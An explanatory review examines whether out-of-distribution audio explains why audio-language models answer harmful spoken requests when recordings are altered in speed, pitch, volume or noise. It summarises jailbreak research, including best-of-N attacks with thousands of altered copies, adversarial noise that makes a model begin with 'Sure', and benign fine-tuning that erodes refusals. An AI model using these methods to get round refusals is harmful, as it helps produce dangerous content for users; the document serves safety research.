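# Out-of-distribution audio as an explanation for why audio-language models fail on altered speech

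## What does an audio-language model do with sound, and when is a sound unfamiliar to it?

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound, usually speech, as input and answers in text or speech. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, for example, takes in a continuous stream of audio and replies in speech (Google DeepMind model card, March 2026). Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, but the models sometimes comply when the request is given as altered audio, meaning a recording changed in speed, pitch, volume, background sound or voice while its words stay the same. One proposed explanation is that altered recordings fall outside the range of sounds the models were trained on. Whether that can be right depends on how the model processes a recording and which sounds each part of the model was trained on.

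### From waveform to answer

Audio-language models usually have three parts connected in sequence, according to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). An encoder turns the sound into vectors (lists of numbers), a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model, called the backbone, produces the answer. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes the steps for one current model.

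The system first resamples the waveform, the record of air pressure over time, to 16,000 values a second, so a ten-second spoken request becomes 160,000 numbers. It then computes a log-mel spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency at each moment. To do this, it cuts the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one every 10 milliseconds, measures the energy of each window in 128 frequency bands, and takes the logarithm. The bands follow the mel scale, which is finer at low frequencies than at high ones, roughly as human hearing is. Ten seconds of speech give about 1,000 columns of 128 values.

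The encoder shortens this sequence sixteenfold and passes it through layers that let each time step draw on the steps around it. It outputs one vector for every 160 milliseconds of audio, or about 62 for the whole request. Alibaba trained this encoder from scratch, but many developers start from Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) lists Whisper as the typical choice, and the encoder of *LongCat-Next* (2026) began as a copy of the one in Whisper large-v3.

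A backbone trained on text cannot use the encoder's vectors directly, so the projector converts them first. As *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026) describes, the projector shortens the sequence and maps the vectors into the space of text embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model. The backbone receives the converted vectors alongside the embeddings of any typed text. It then generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution that depends on the earlier text and the encoded audio.

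In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser writes out a transcript and a text-only language model answers it. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, point out that this discards accent, emotion and speaking style. Altering the speech can then change the answer only by causing transcription errors, because if the transcript is right, the language model receives the same input it would have received from the original recording. In an audio-language model, the alteration can reach the backbone along with the words.

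Models differ in how much of the sound reaches the backbone. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) built cascades from Whisper and the same backbones that several audio-language models use, then compared each model's answers with its cascade's, example by example. When sorting news stories by topic, Ultravox agreed with its matched cascade almost completely (0.93 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is full agreement), and its hidden layers contained something close to a literal transcript. Qwen2-Audio, an Alibaba model from 2024, agreed with its own cascade much less, with a score as low as 0.54 when judging whether a film review was positive.

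Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Sound Go?*, measured how much information about sound, besides the words, a model retains. They compared representations, the vectors of internal activations a model computes for an input at a given layer. In a small model with a Whisper encoder, changing the speaker shifted the last-layer representation about 0.9 times as much, on average, as changing the sentence. But information in a representation does not necessarily affect the model's answer. On a task with musical notes, a simple classifier could identify the right answer from the last layer far more often than the model gave it, by up to 83 percentage points.

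### What each training stage covers

The encoder gets its widest range of sound from speech-recognition training, in which it learns to reproduce transcripts together with a temporary text-writing component. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio from many environments, microphones, speakers and languages. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder trained on 20 million hours, of which 80% was Chinese and English speech with machine-made transcripts, 10% was speech in other languages and 10% was audio-understanding tasks. Its successor in Qwen3.5-Omni used 40 million hours. The newest of these encoders, described in the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), also learned from tens of millions of hours of audio, some of it speech without transcripts.

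The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If "turn off the kitchen light" is transcribed as "turn off the chicken light now", one word is wrong and one is added, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%. The larger version of Qwen3.5-Omni has a word error rate of 1.11% on clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks.

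Even millions of hours of training audio may not include a given artificial alteration. Radford and colleagues at first used no data augmentation, which means adding artificially changed copies of recordings, and relied on the variety of internet audio instead. They later retrained the largest model with a method that hides parts of the spectrogram. Internet audio contains plenty of fast talkers and noisy streets, but we can't tell from the number of hours how much of it is speech that software has shifted in pitch.

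Next the developer connects the encoder to the backbone and teaches the whole model to follow spoken instructions. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the Qwen Team first kept the backbone frozen while the connecting parts and then the encoders adapted to it. The team then trained all parts together on about 4 trillion tokens, nearly half of them audio, and afterwards trained the model on conversations. One step of the conversation training paired text queries with spoken versions of the same queries. The model's answer to the text became the target for the spoken version, because the text answers were better. The Qwen Team says it used this step to improve fluency, reasoning and task completion. In principle the step also teaches the model to refuse spoken requests that it refuses in text, but only for the requests and voices in the pairs. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes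 a similar process for the older Qwen2-Audio, which ended with training on answers that human annotators had marked as good or bad.

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, uses mostly text. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, studied three open models and attribute their refusals of spoken requests to the backbone's text training, which no audio-specific safety data reinforced. Closed models may differ, and their makers publish less about training. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes safety work on speech. OpenAI tested the model by converting existing text evaluations into audio with a speech synthesiser, and sometimes reused recordings from its red teamers (people it asked to provoke failures) to check a variety of voices.

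Refusals learned from text largely carry over to ordinary speech. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that moving from text to audio only slightly reduced refusals of plainly harmful requests, and Gemini 3 Pro refused more of them as clean audio (92.1%) than as English text (82.5%). *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) tested older models and found most of them less safe on speech than on text. The two results are consistent if newer models transfer refusals better, but Gemini's high refusal rate was measured on clean audio and may not hold for altered speech.

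Some training stages cover a wider range of audio than others, largely because their data is easier to collect. Speech recognition training needs only recordings and transcripts, and a machine can write the transcripts. Instruction training needs a good answer to each recording. Refusal training in audio would need harmful requests spoken in many voices and conditions, while plenty of harmful requests already exist as text. A sped-up recording can therefore be familiar to the encoder even if the data that taught the model to refuse contained nothing like it.

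### The common alterations

*Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on recordings with changes of speed, pitch, volume, background noise, accent and emotion. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) used several of the same alterations and added music and background speech. Reverberation, the echo of a room, is another common alteration. Each alteration changes the spectrogram in its own way and has some natural counterpart.

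| Alteration | Effect on the spectrogram | Natural counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Squeezes or stretches the pattern in time | Fast and slow talkers |
| Pitch | Moves the voice's energy up or down in frequency | High and deep voices |
| Volume | Adds a constant to every value, until the recording distorts | Near and distant microphones |
| Background noise or music | Fills the gaps between speech sounds | Streets, cafés, video soundtracks |
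| Reverberation | Smears each sound into the next | Large, bare rooms |
| Accent | Changes the speech sounds themselves | Regional and non-native speakers |
| Emotion | Changes pitch, loudness and timing together | Angry, sad or excited speech |

These alterations have natural counterparts, so calling any of them unfamiliar requires caution. A slightly faster voice is ordinary speech, though few people have ever recorded a voice at several times its normal speed. Background noise can cause problems even for products built to handle it. Google DeepMind (2026) warns in an August model card that Gemini 3.5 Live Translate may not ignore all of it.

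For background sound there is a standard measure of strength, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

Power is the average of the squared waveform values. If the speech has a power of 0.02 and the noise 0.002, the ratio is 10, its logarithm is 1, and the SNR is 10 dB. Equal powers give 0 dB, and noise ten times as strong as the speech gives −10 dB, so a lower SNR means worse conditions. Billa mixed the babble of many talkers into recordings at levels from 15 down to 0 dB. At 0 dB, the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now several generations old, fell from 90.4% to 80.2% on the film reviews, while a cascade with Whisper in front lost only 2.6 points. No equivalent measure covers all the other alterations, so a change of pitch and a change of noise level have no common scale of severity.

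### Distribution, shift and out-of-distribution

The distribution of a dataset is how often each kind of input occurs in it. Distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of a model's training data and its test data. If p_train(x) and p_test(x) are the probabilities of a recording x occurring in training and in testing, there is a shift whenever the two functions differ.

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks. Both had a word error rate of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech recordings. On Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers recorded themselves, the audiobook model's error rate was 29.9% and Whisper's was 9.0%. The task was the same on both datasets, but Whisper, which had a broader training set, coped far better with the change in recordings.

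An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data a model trained on, by some stated measure. That measure could be the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the speaking rate, or the distance between a recording's representation and those of the training recordings. An input can be OOD by one measure but not another. For example, clear speech with a raised pitch may have an excellent SNR but a representation far from anything in the training set.

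Whether a recording is out-of-distribution (OOD) for an audio-language model depends on which training data it is compared with. The same recording may be in-distribution for speech recognition and OOD for safety training. A strong recognition score on noisy speech is good evidence that the encoder handles noise, but weak evidence about refusals, because a different part of the model learned those from different data.

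### Three ways to fail

A model can mishear a recording and extract the wrong words. Even when it extracts the right words, it can answer incorrectly or answer a request that it should have refused.

Billa's comparison shows why transcription errors and reasoning errors need separate counts. In one case, Ultravox and its cascade both turned "mountie" into "Amante", lost the clue that the question was about Canada and picked the wrong city. But 81% of the news stories that both systems misclassified had a correct transcription, so the fault lay in the reasoning. Word error rate can also mislead because it weighs all words alike, so losing a single "not" barely changes the rate even though it may reverse the meaning.

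The third failure can occur even when the model hears and reasons correctly. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, an open model, on harmless recordings chosen for their similarity to harmful ones, and the share of harmful spoken requests it answered rose from 4.62% to 87.12%. The encoder was frozen during this training, so it produced the same vectors as before. The models in their study could still tell harmful content from harmless, but had stopped refusing harmful requests. Mishearing can hide this failure, because a model that cannot make out a harmful request will seldom give a useful answer to it. A separate comprehension score helps to tell the two apart. Aloufi and colleagues include one, though they use it to check whether a model understands the same prompt equally well across speakers' genders, accents and emotions.

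Papers usually measure the third failure by the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. They also call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. A response that doesn't refuse the request counts only if it is harmful. In the study of speakers' emotions, the non-refusal rate of an older model, SALMONN 7B, rose by 67.14% from text to speech, but its rate of unsafe answers rose by only 4.47%.

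The measured share of harmful requests that a model answers depends heavily on how the answers are judged and how many times each request is tried. The judge is usually another language model. Roh and colleagues count whatever their classifier labels harmful, while Cheng and colleagues also require an answer of at least 50 words. Cheng and colleagues gave the model each recording once, so their results estimate how often a single recording gets through. GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful answers to 0.7% of the openly harmful requests in unaltered form, and to at most 2.2% under any single alteration. Hughes and colleagues counted a request as answered if any one of thousands of altered copies succeeded, which estimates how often a persistent attacker gets through. They reported 71% for the speech version of GPT-4o in 2024.

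## What does the out-of-distribution hypothesis claim, and where does it come from?

The out-of-distribution hypothesis is that audio-language models are vulnerable when audio signals are "pushed further out of distribution than they are accustomed to". It comes from one sentence in an appendix to a study that Hughes and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025. In December 2024 they sent four models up to 7,200 altered versions of each of 159 spoken harmful requests. They eventually got a harmful answer to 59% of the requests from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most resistant of the four, and to 87% from DiVA, an open model. They offered the hypothesis as a conjecture after noticing that the alterations that worked tended to cluster together. They did not specify which distribution they meant, or how to measure how far outside it a recording lies.

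### The cluster analysis

The authors wanted to know whether particular alterations suited particular topics, for example whether changing the speed worked especially well for requests about hacking. They described each of a set of alterations that had worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash by six numbers, for its speed, pitch, volume and three kinds of background sound. They used UMAP to reduce the six numbers to three, then k-means to group the alterations into five clusters. When they coloured a plot of the requests' wording by these clusters, no pattern appeared, so the choice of alteration seemed unrelated to the topic. They offered the conjecture about unfamiliar audio to explain the clusters themselves.

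However, k-means returns as many clusters as the user asks for. It starts with K of the points as provisional centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This makes the points in each cluster close to their centre, but no step checks whether the data contain K groups, or any groups at all. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) demonstrated this by using k-means to split 100 simulated points from a single bell-shaped distribution into three clusters. An ordinary significance test finds a difference between such clusters far too often, because the algorithm formed them by separating points that differ. The five clusters of alterations could have arisen in the same way.

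The conjecture is about distance, and UMAP makes the picture harder to interpret because it tries to keep neighbouring points together at the expense of other distances. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* notes that UMAP is known to exaggerate differences between clusters and to fail to show how densely the points are packed. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), a mathematical analysis of the method, warns against taking its plots at face value and recommends checking them with experiments. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, argue that such plots of single-cell data provide real biological information, but they agree that the plots do not preserve the original distances.

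Even genuine clusters would not have shown that some alterations work better than others, because the analysis included only successful ones. Hughes and colleagues drew all their settings from one bell-shaped distribution, in which middling values are more common than extreme ones. Successful and unsuccessful alterations would therefore both bunch together, even if success were pure chance. The relevant quantity is the success rate within a cluster:

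P(success | cluster) = P(cluster | success) × P(success) / P(cluster)

Suppose that 40% of the successful alterations fall in one cluster. If 40% of all attempts also fall there, its alterations succeed at the average rate. If only 10% of all attempts do, its alterations succeed at four times the average rate. The plot of successes gives the first term on the right but not P(cluster), so it can't show which case holds.

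The settings also don't establish how far a recording is from the training data. The six numbers describe the changes made to a recording, but how the result sounds also depends on the original. The same increase in speed can make a slow talker sound ordinary and a fast talker unintelligible. A test of the conjecture would need successful and unsuccessful versions of the same requests, a measure of how far each is from the training audio or a reasonable substitute, and a comparison of the two groups at equal levels of intelligibility. The same appendix compares the encodings of successful and unsuccessful recordings, which showed no separation, but it doesn't measure their distance from the training data.

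Hughes and colleagues' main explanation is that repeated alteration varies the input, which a persistent attacker can exploit because the models' answers are partly random and sensitive to small changes. Their paper therefore doesn't depend on the out-of-distribution conjecture. The conjecture could still be true, but the cluster analysis meant to support it is too weak to do so.

### Three versions of the claim

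To test the hypothesis, we need to know which training data the altered audio is supposed to be unlike. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give a definition that separates the stages of training. Let p_k(x) be the probability of an input x in the data for stage k. The input is OOD for that stage if it is unlikely in some specified sense, for instance if

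p_k(x) < τ_k

where τ_k is a threshold chosen for the stage. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may be familiar from pretraining, the first and broadest stage, but unfamiliar from the later training on instructions. A model that fails on it has the knowledge but doesn't follow the instruction. For an audio-language model, the choice of stage leads to three different claims.

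The acoustic version is that models fail because the sound itself is outside the range of the training audio. This is the most literal reading of the original sentence, which refers to audio signals. But unfamiliar sound would most naturally make a model misrecognise words, which makes a harmful answer less likely. The acoustic version therefore needs the further assumption that unfamiliar sound disrupts whatever triggers a refusal before it makes the words unrecognisable.

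In the representation version of the hypothesis, the backbone fails because altered audio reaches it as vectors unlike those it was trained on. Researchers first proposed this idea for images. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) attributes the loss of refusals to a shift away from the representations for which the backbone was optimised. In the three models it examined, adding an image clearly separated an input's representations from those of text alone, even when the image was blank or pure noise.

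Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rebellion*, applied similar reasoning to audio. They define representation drift as the straight-line distance between a model's representations of the original and the attacked request:

drift = ‖h(attacked) − h(original)‖

where h is the output of a given layer. They tested the 2024 model Qwen2-Audio after training it to reason about safety. Their attack added noise designed to make the model begin its answer with "Sure", so it was more targeted than an ordinary change of speed or pitch. Without the noise, the model never predicted "Sure" as the first word of its answer to a harmful request. With it, the model did so for at least 74% of the requests, although the representations had moved only slightly. The authors conjecture that the drift causes the failure. But the noise was built to produce that word, so the result shows that the attack worked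 and leaves the role of drift open.

Drift is also different from distance to the training data. Replacing one common voice with another could cause a large drift, as Jo and colleagues' comparison of speakers suggests, even when both resemble voices in the training data.

*MMAligner* (2026), which studies models that take images, distinguishes two ways an unusual input might avoid refusal. The input might disable the refusal mechanism that the backbone learned from text, or the mechanism might still work but the input falls on the wrong side of its boundary. *MMAligner* reports evidence that the mechanism still works. If this also holds for audio, "unlike the training data" describes the fault too vaguely, because the direction a representation moves matters as well as the distance.

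In the refusal-coverage version of the hypothesis, altered audio is familiar enough for the model to understand, but safety training did not cover it. In the notation above, p_k(x) is high for speech-recognition training and low for safety training. The claim has to be specific to altered speech, because *VoxSafeBench* found that models refuse harmful requests in clean speech almost as often as in text.

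### Mismatched generalisation

The refusal-coverage version takes an older idea about text and applies it to sound. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that safety training can fail through mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied dataset than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training does not cover. When a harmful request relies on one of these abilities, the model can understand and answer it but has not learned to refuse it.

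Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. On a set of 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% in plain English and 34% with one form of Base64 prompt. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% in either form. It couldn't read the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies to them were unclear, so its low rate there doesn't show that it was safer. A more capable model can therefore be more vulnerable, and Wei and colleagues concluded that scaling up would not solve the problem. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model's abilities.

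These models are now several generations old, and Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly because the training data was secret. They also proposed another cause of failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt puts the model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to be safe. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation again with text prompts that combine techniques that a model resists individually, because a combination may fall outside the range of safety training even if its parts do not. Hughes and colleagues reasoned similarly about audio after finding that single alterations raised the harmful-response rate by at most about five percentage points.

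The most detailed version of the idea is for images. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, break the harmful-response rate A at strength of alteration s into three factors:

A(s) = I(s) × [1 − r(s)] × q(s)

I is the probability that the model still recognizes the harmful intent, r is the probability that it refuses if it does, and q is the probability that an answer is harmful and on target if the model has recognized the intent and not refused. With invented numbers, an unaltered request with I = 1, r = 0.98 and q = 0.9 gives a rate of 1.8%. A moderate alteration with I = 0.9, r = 0.8 and q = 0.8 gives 14.4%, and an extreme one with I = 0.2, r = 0.5 and q = 0.5 gives 5%. As the alteration gets stronger, the rate rises as long as 1 − r grows by a larger factor than I × q shrinks, then falls.

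Zhou and colleagues found this pattern when they shuffled pieces of an image. GPT-5's refusal rate fell from 97.7% to 91.1% under mild shuffling and to 85.2% under the strongest. The average harmfulness of its answers rose from 1.45 to 2.24 under mild shuffling, then fell to 1.73 under the strongest, even though the model refused less often. The effect also depended on the model refusing often before shuffling. In older open models that already answered most harmful requests, shuffling mostly made the answers less harmful.

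The authors caution that they have not demonstrated the cause. The formula requires only that refusal be more fragile than understanding, which could be true without a gap in safety training, for example if refusal depends on finer distinctions. A rise and fall in harmful answers to altered audio would fit the refusal-coverage version, but it could also fit the other two.

### What each version predicts

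The versions differ more clearly when we look beyond the harmful-response rate. The predictions below follow from their definitions.

| | Acoustic version | Representation version | Refusal-coverage version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of alteration | Failures rise once the sound leaves the range heard in training, until the words are lost | Failures follow the shift in the backbone's input, even if the change is barely audible | Failures rise where safety data runs out, and fall when the model stops understanding |
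| Differences between models | Encoders trained on more varied sound give safer models | Models that turn altered and normal speech into similar vectors are safer | Good listeners with narrow safety training are the most vulnerable |
| Distance from training data | Successful recordings lie further from the encoder's training audio | Successful recordings give vectors further from those the backbone trained on | Successful recordings lie further from the safety data, but may be close to the speech-recognition data |
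| Comprehension | Recognition weakens along with refusal | Recognition may survive, but harmless tasks suffer too | Recognition and harmless tasks survive while refusal weakens |
| Broader training | More varied audio in encoder training helps, even without refusals | Matching the vectors of altered and normal speech helps | Examples of refusing altered requests help, and harmless altered audio alone does not |

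All three versions predict that a cascaded system will refuse as usual if its transcript is correct. If such a system failed as often as an audio-language model with the same backbone, none of the three versions would explain the failures.

The acoustic version of the hypothesis would be wrong if recordings that got harmful responses were no further from the encoder's training audio than equally intelligible recordings that didn't. It would also count against the hypothesis if familiar street noise weakened refusals as much as sounds absent from the training data, or if retraining the encoder on an alteration improved recognition but left the rate of harmful responses unchanged.

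The most direct test of the representation version would be to move the vectors of an altered recording back to where the original recording's vectors lie and check whether the model refuses again. If it still complied, the shift in the backbone's input would not be the cause. If it refused, the shift would matter, but the altered vectors might not have been unfamiliar, since they could have crossed a refusal boundary while staying within the range of familiar inputs.

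Two results would count most heavily against the refusal-coverage version. The first is that a model fails as often on alterations included in its safety training as on those left out. The second is that altered audio makes the model worse at harmless spoken tasks to the same degree as it makes it worse at refusing, which would suggest that the alterations impair the whole model.

The refusal-coverage and representation versions can both be true. A backbone that learned to refuse harmful requests from text may not refuse them in altered audio because its safety training never included the vectors that such audio produces. The first version then describes this gap in terms of training data, and the second describes it in terms of activations. The versions differ when the vectors are unlike anything in the backbone's training, including its training on harmless tasks, because performance on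 those tasks should then drop as well.

### Why an undefined "OOD" fits any result

Without a definition of "out of distribution", the hypothesis can explain both a model's success and its failure. Hughes and colleagues suggest that single alterations had little effect because training covered them well, and that effective alterations worked because they were out of distribution. Both suggestions are plausible, but Hughes and colleagues inferred coverage from whether the model failed instead of measuring it, so the opposite results would have supported the same explanation. Switching between versions of the hypothesis makes it even easier to fit any result. If a mild alteration breaks a model, someone can say that the safety data lacked it, and if a severe one does not, that the encoder was trained on worse audio.

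Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are also hard to define for models that take text or images. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, calls defining them for a language model "very difficult, if not impossible" in general, though more feasible for a specific task. *OODBench* (2026) makes a similar point about models that take images. Older tests could count an object as OOD if it belonged to none of the categories in the training set, but a model that answers open-ended questions has no fixed list of categories. *OODBench* also distinguishes semantic shift, where the correct labels change, from covariate shift, where the inputs change but the labels stay the same. Altered audio is covariate shift, since a harmful request still calls for a refusal however it sounds.

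The hypothesis is also hard to test without access to the training data. Wang and colleagues call a training distribution fully observable if outsiders have a representative sample of it, partially observable if they have only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part, and unobservable if they have no sample. The data for closed models is often unobservable, so researchers have to use a substitute, such as a public collection of speech, and show that it is reasonable. Open models allow closer tests only if the developer has also released the training data.

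A testable claim specifies the training stage, the measure and the threshold before anyone looks at the model's answers. For example, it might predict that a model will give more harmful answers to recordings noisier than 99% of its encoder's training audio than to less noisy recordings of the same requests, when it transcribes both equally well. If the noisier recordings did not get more harmful answers, that form of the acoustic version of the hypothesis would be false.

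## How is out-of-distribution robustness usually tested in multimodal models?

Researchers usually test out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness by measuring how much worse a model does on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones. Tests of multimodal models, which take images or sound as well as text, follow methods first developed for image classifiers. Some tests damage ordinary inputs by set amounts, some use data from a different source, and some include questions that the model should decline to answer. Safety tests check whether a model still refuses harmful requests after the input has been changed. These tests can show that a model is fragile, but they seldom establish that the unusual inputs were unlike its training data, which the hypothesis about altered speech requires.

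### Corrupted copies and naturally different data

Hendrycks and Dietterich created the best-known test with corrupted inputs, ImageNet-C, in 2019. They copied photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. The correct labels stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the corruption. Classifiers of that time typically learned from ImageNet alone, and Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on the test corruptions, so a heavily corrupted photograph was clearly unlike the training data.

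WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, gathers ten datasets with naturally occurring differences between the training and test data. In one of them, researchers train a tumour detector on tissue slides from several hospitals and test it on slides from another. Such shifts are realistic, but hospitals differ in their patients, stains and scanners, so researchers can't tell which difference caused a drop in accuracy. Radford and colleagues' comparison of audiobooks with volunteers' recordings has the same limitation, because the speakers, microphones and sentences all changed. Tests that corrupt existing recordings are a closer match for altered speech, because the words stay the same and only the sound changes.

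### Measuring the loss

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop:

drop = accuracy on ordinary inputs − accuracy on shifted inputs

How much a given drop matters depends on how much the model needed the input in the first place. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, therefore compare the drop with the benefit that a model gets from seeing an image at all. They remove the image, count how many multiple-choice questions the model still answers correctly from the text, and compute:

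visual gain = accuracy with the clean image − accuracy with no image

relative corruption error = drop / visual gain × 100%

The study tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on what is in the picture, and MMMU-Pro, whose questions depend more on knowledge and reasoning. The table shows which corruption hurt the model most on each.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
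|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with clean images | 88.4% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy with no images | 40.2% | 24.4% |
| Accuracy under the worst corruption | 62.1% | 24.1% |
| Accuracy drop | 26.3 points | 7.4 points |
| Visual gain | 48.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Relative corruption error | 55% | 104% |

The drop on MMMU-Pro was small, but it erased the model's entire gain from having the image. Relative corruption error, which divides the drop by that gain, becomes unstable when the gain is small. Averaged over all corruptions, it was −6.8% for the same model on MMMU-Pro, which taken literally means that damaged images helped. But 6.8% of the 7.1-point gain is about half a point, or fewer than three of the 532 questions.

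This measure can't be applied directly to spoken requests, because removing the sound also removes the question. Speech tests more often divide accuracy on altered recordings by accuracy on unaltered ones.

ImageNet-C introduced another measure, the mean corruption error. For each corruption, it divides a model's total errors across the severity levels by those of a reference model, then averages the ratios. On MMBench, Saxena and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-30B had a mean corruption error of 62.9% with Gemma-3-12B as the reference. This low score doesn't show that Qwen is much more robust, because nearly all of its advantage was already present on clean images, where its error rate was 9.3% and Gemma's was 14.7%, a ratio of 63%.

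Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020, corrects for this. Researchers plot many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on ordinary data and fit a curve. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above the curve:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy predicted from the ordinary score

Whisper and the audiobook recogniser had equal scores on LibriSpeech, so the audiobook recogniser's accuracy on Common Voice can serve as a rough prediction of Whisper's. Word accuracy (100% minus the word error rate) was 70.1% for the audiobook recogniser and 91.0% for Whisper, which gives Whisper an effective robustness of 20.9 points. A proper estimate would use many comparison models instead of one. The same correction would suit harmful-response rates, because a model that already answers many unaltered harmful requests will probably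 answer many altered ones too.

### Severity and difficulty

Researchers who run corruption tests generally assume that stronger damage makes an input harder for a model. Saxena and colleagues tested this assumption on 11 open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used 133 conditions, made up of 42 corruptions at low, medium and high severity and seven changes without severity levels, such as flipping the image.

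The visible strength of a corruption predicted its effect on accuracy poorly. Averaged over nine models, a strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy on MMBench by only 1.6 points. The mildest setting of glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels, lowered it by 8.1 points, and glass blur often did less harm at higher settings. Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 corruptions caused at their highest setting. Enlarging the image by resampling was among the most harmful changes, and the largest single drop was about 34 points.

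Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of mild corruptions lowered accuracy on MMBench by no more than one percentage point. An average over all corruptions can hide a few severe failures, so the study also reports the worst drop and the share of conditions in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. InternVL3.5-4B lost that much in 13 of the 133 conditions.

The paper suggests, without testing it, that rearranging pixels does so much harm because vision encoders process images in small patches. Researchers set severity levels by human perception, which may not match how unfamiliar the changes are to a model. In audio, for example, a faint software artefact may be less familiar to a model than loud street noise. A harmful-response rate that doesn't rise with severity is therefore weak evidence against the OOD hypothesis, unless someone has shown that the more severe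 recordings are less like the training data.

### Labelling inputs without the training data

*OODBench*, from February 2026, labels images as OOD without access to the tested models' training data. It uses two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, that score how well a description fits an image. If an object is in the image but its description gets a very low score, or a wrong description scores higher, the scoring model marks that image-object pair as OOD. Pairs marked by only one of the two models form a "simple" set, and pairs marked by both form a "hard" set. People then check a sample.

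The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on whether an object is present. Each question is also asked in the negative, so a model gains nothing by always answering yes. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 92.0% on ordinary pairs, 73.4% on the simple set and 65.1% on the hard set, where guessing would score 50%. The other nine models also did worse on the hard set than on ordinary pairs.

The labels don't seem to depend much on the choice of scoring models. Using two different ones changed the accuracy of four tested models by at most 2.2 points. But a low score can also mean that an object is small, half hidden or off to one side, and the benchmark's definition of OOD deliberately includes objects that are not the main subject of the picture. A model can therefore miss an object even if it saw many like it in training. Some of the lost accuracy was also recovered without new training.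 Telling Gemini to work step by step raised its accuracy on the hard set from 63.5% to 73.5%.

The researchers also used the models' results to decide what counted as OOD. They used two scoring models partly because the tested models did worse on images marked by two than on images marked by one, three or four. They chose the threshold that gave the widest gap between the simple and hard sets for one model. For closed models, they treated the fall in accuracy as evidence that the images were OOD, so it would be circular to then explain the fall by unfamiliarity. A similar method for audio, such as one that marked recordings when a speech recogniser had low confidence, would not separate unfamiliar speech from speech that is hard to hear.

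For open models there is some independent evidence. The researchers searched training data for close matches to images they had labelled by the same rules, and calculated an overlap of at most 5% for 49 of the 50 models. The models are therefore unlikely to have memorised the images. However, the training data could still have included the same kinds of image, since a model can learn to recognise bicycles from different photographs.

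### Declining to answer

*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on text models, accepts either the correct answer or "not known" as a valid response to OOD input. Counting only correct answers penalises sensible caution, but a model can score well on a test that rewards every refusal by never answering.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to measure both mistakes in *MMOOC*, a benchmark from July. They wrote or adapted more than 41,000 questions about images. Some have no reliable answer, for instance because they concern an object that isn't in the picture or something outside the frame. Others include a misleading remark but can still be answered. A model's score on the first kind combines how often it declines to answer with how well it explains why. Its score on the second kind combines accuracy with the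 quality of its reasoning.

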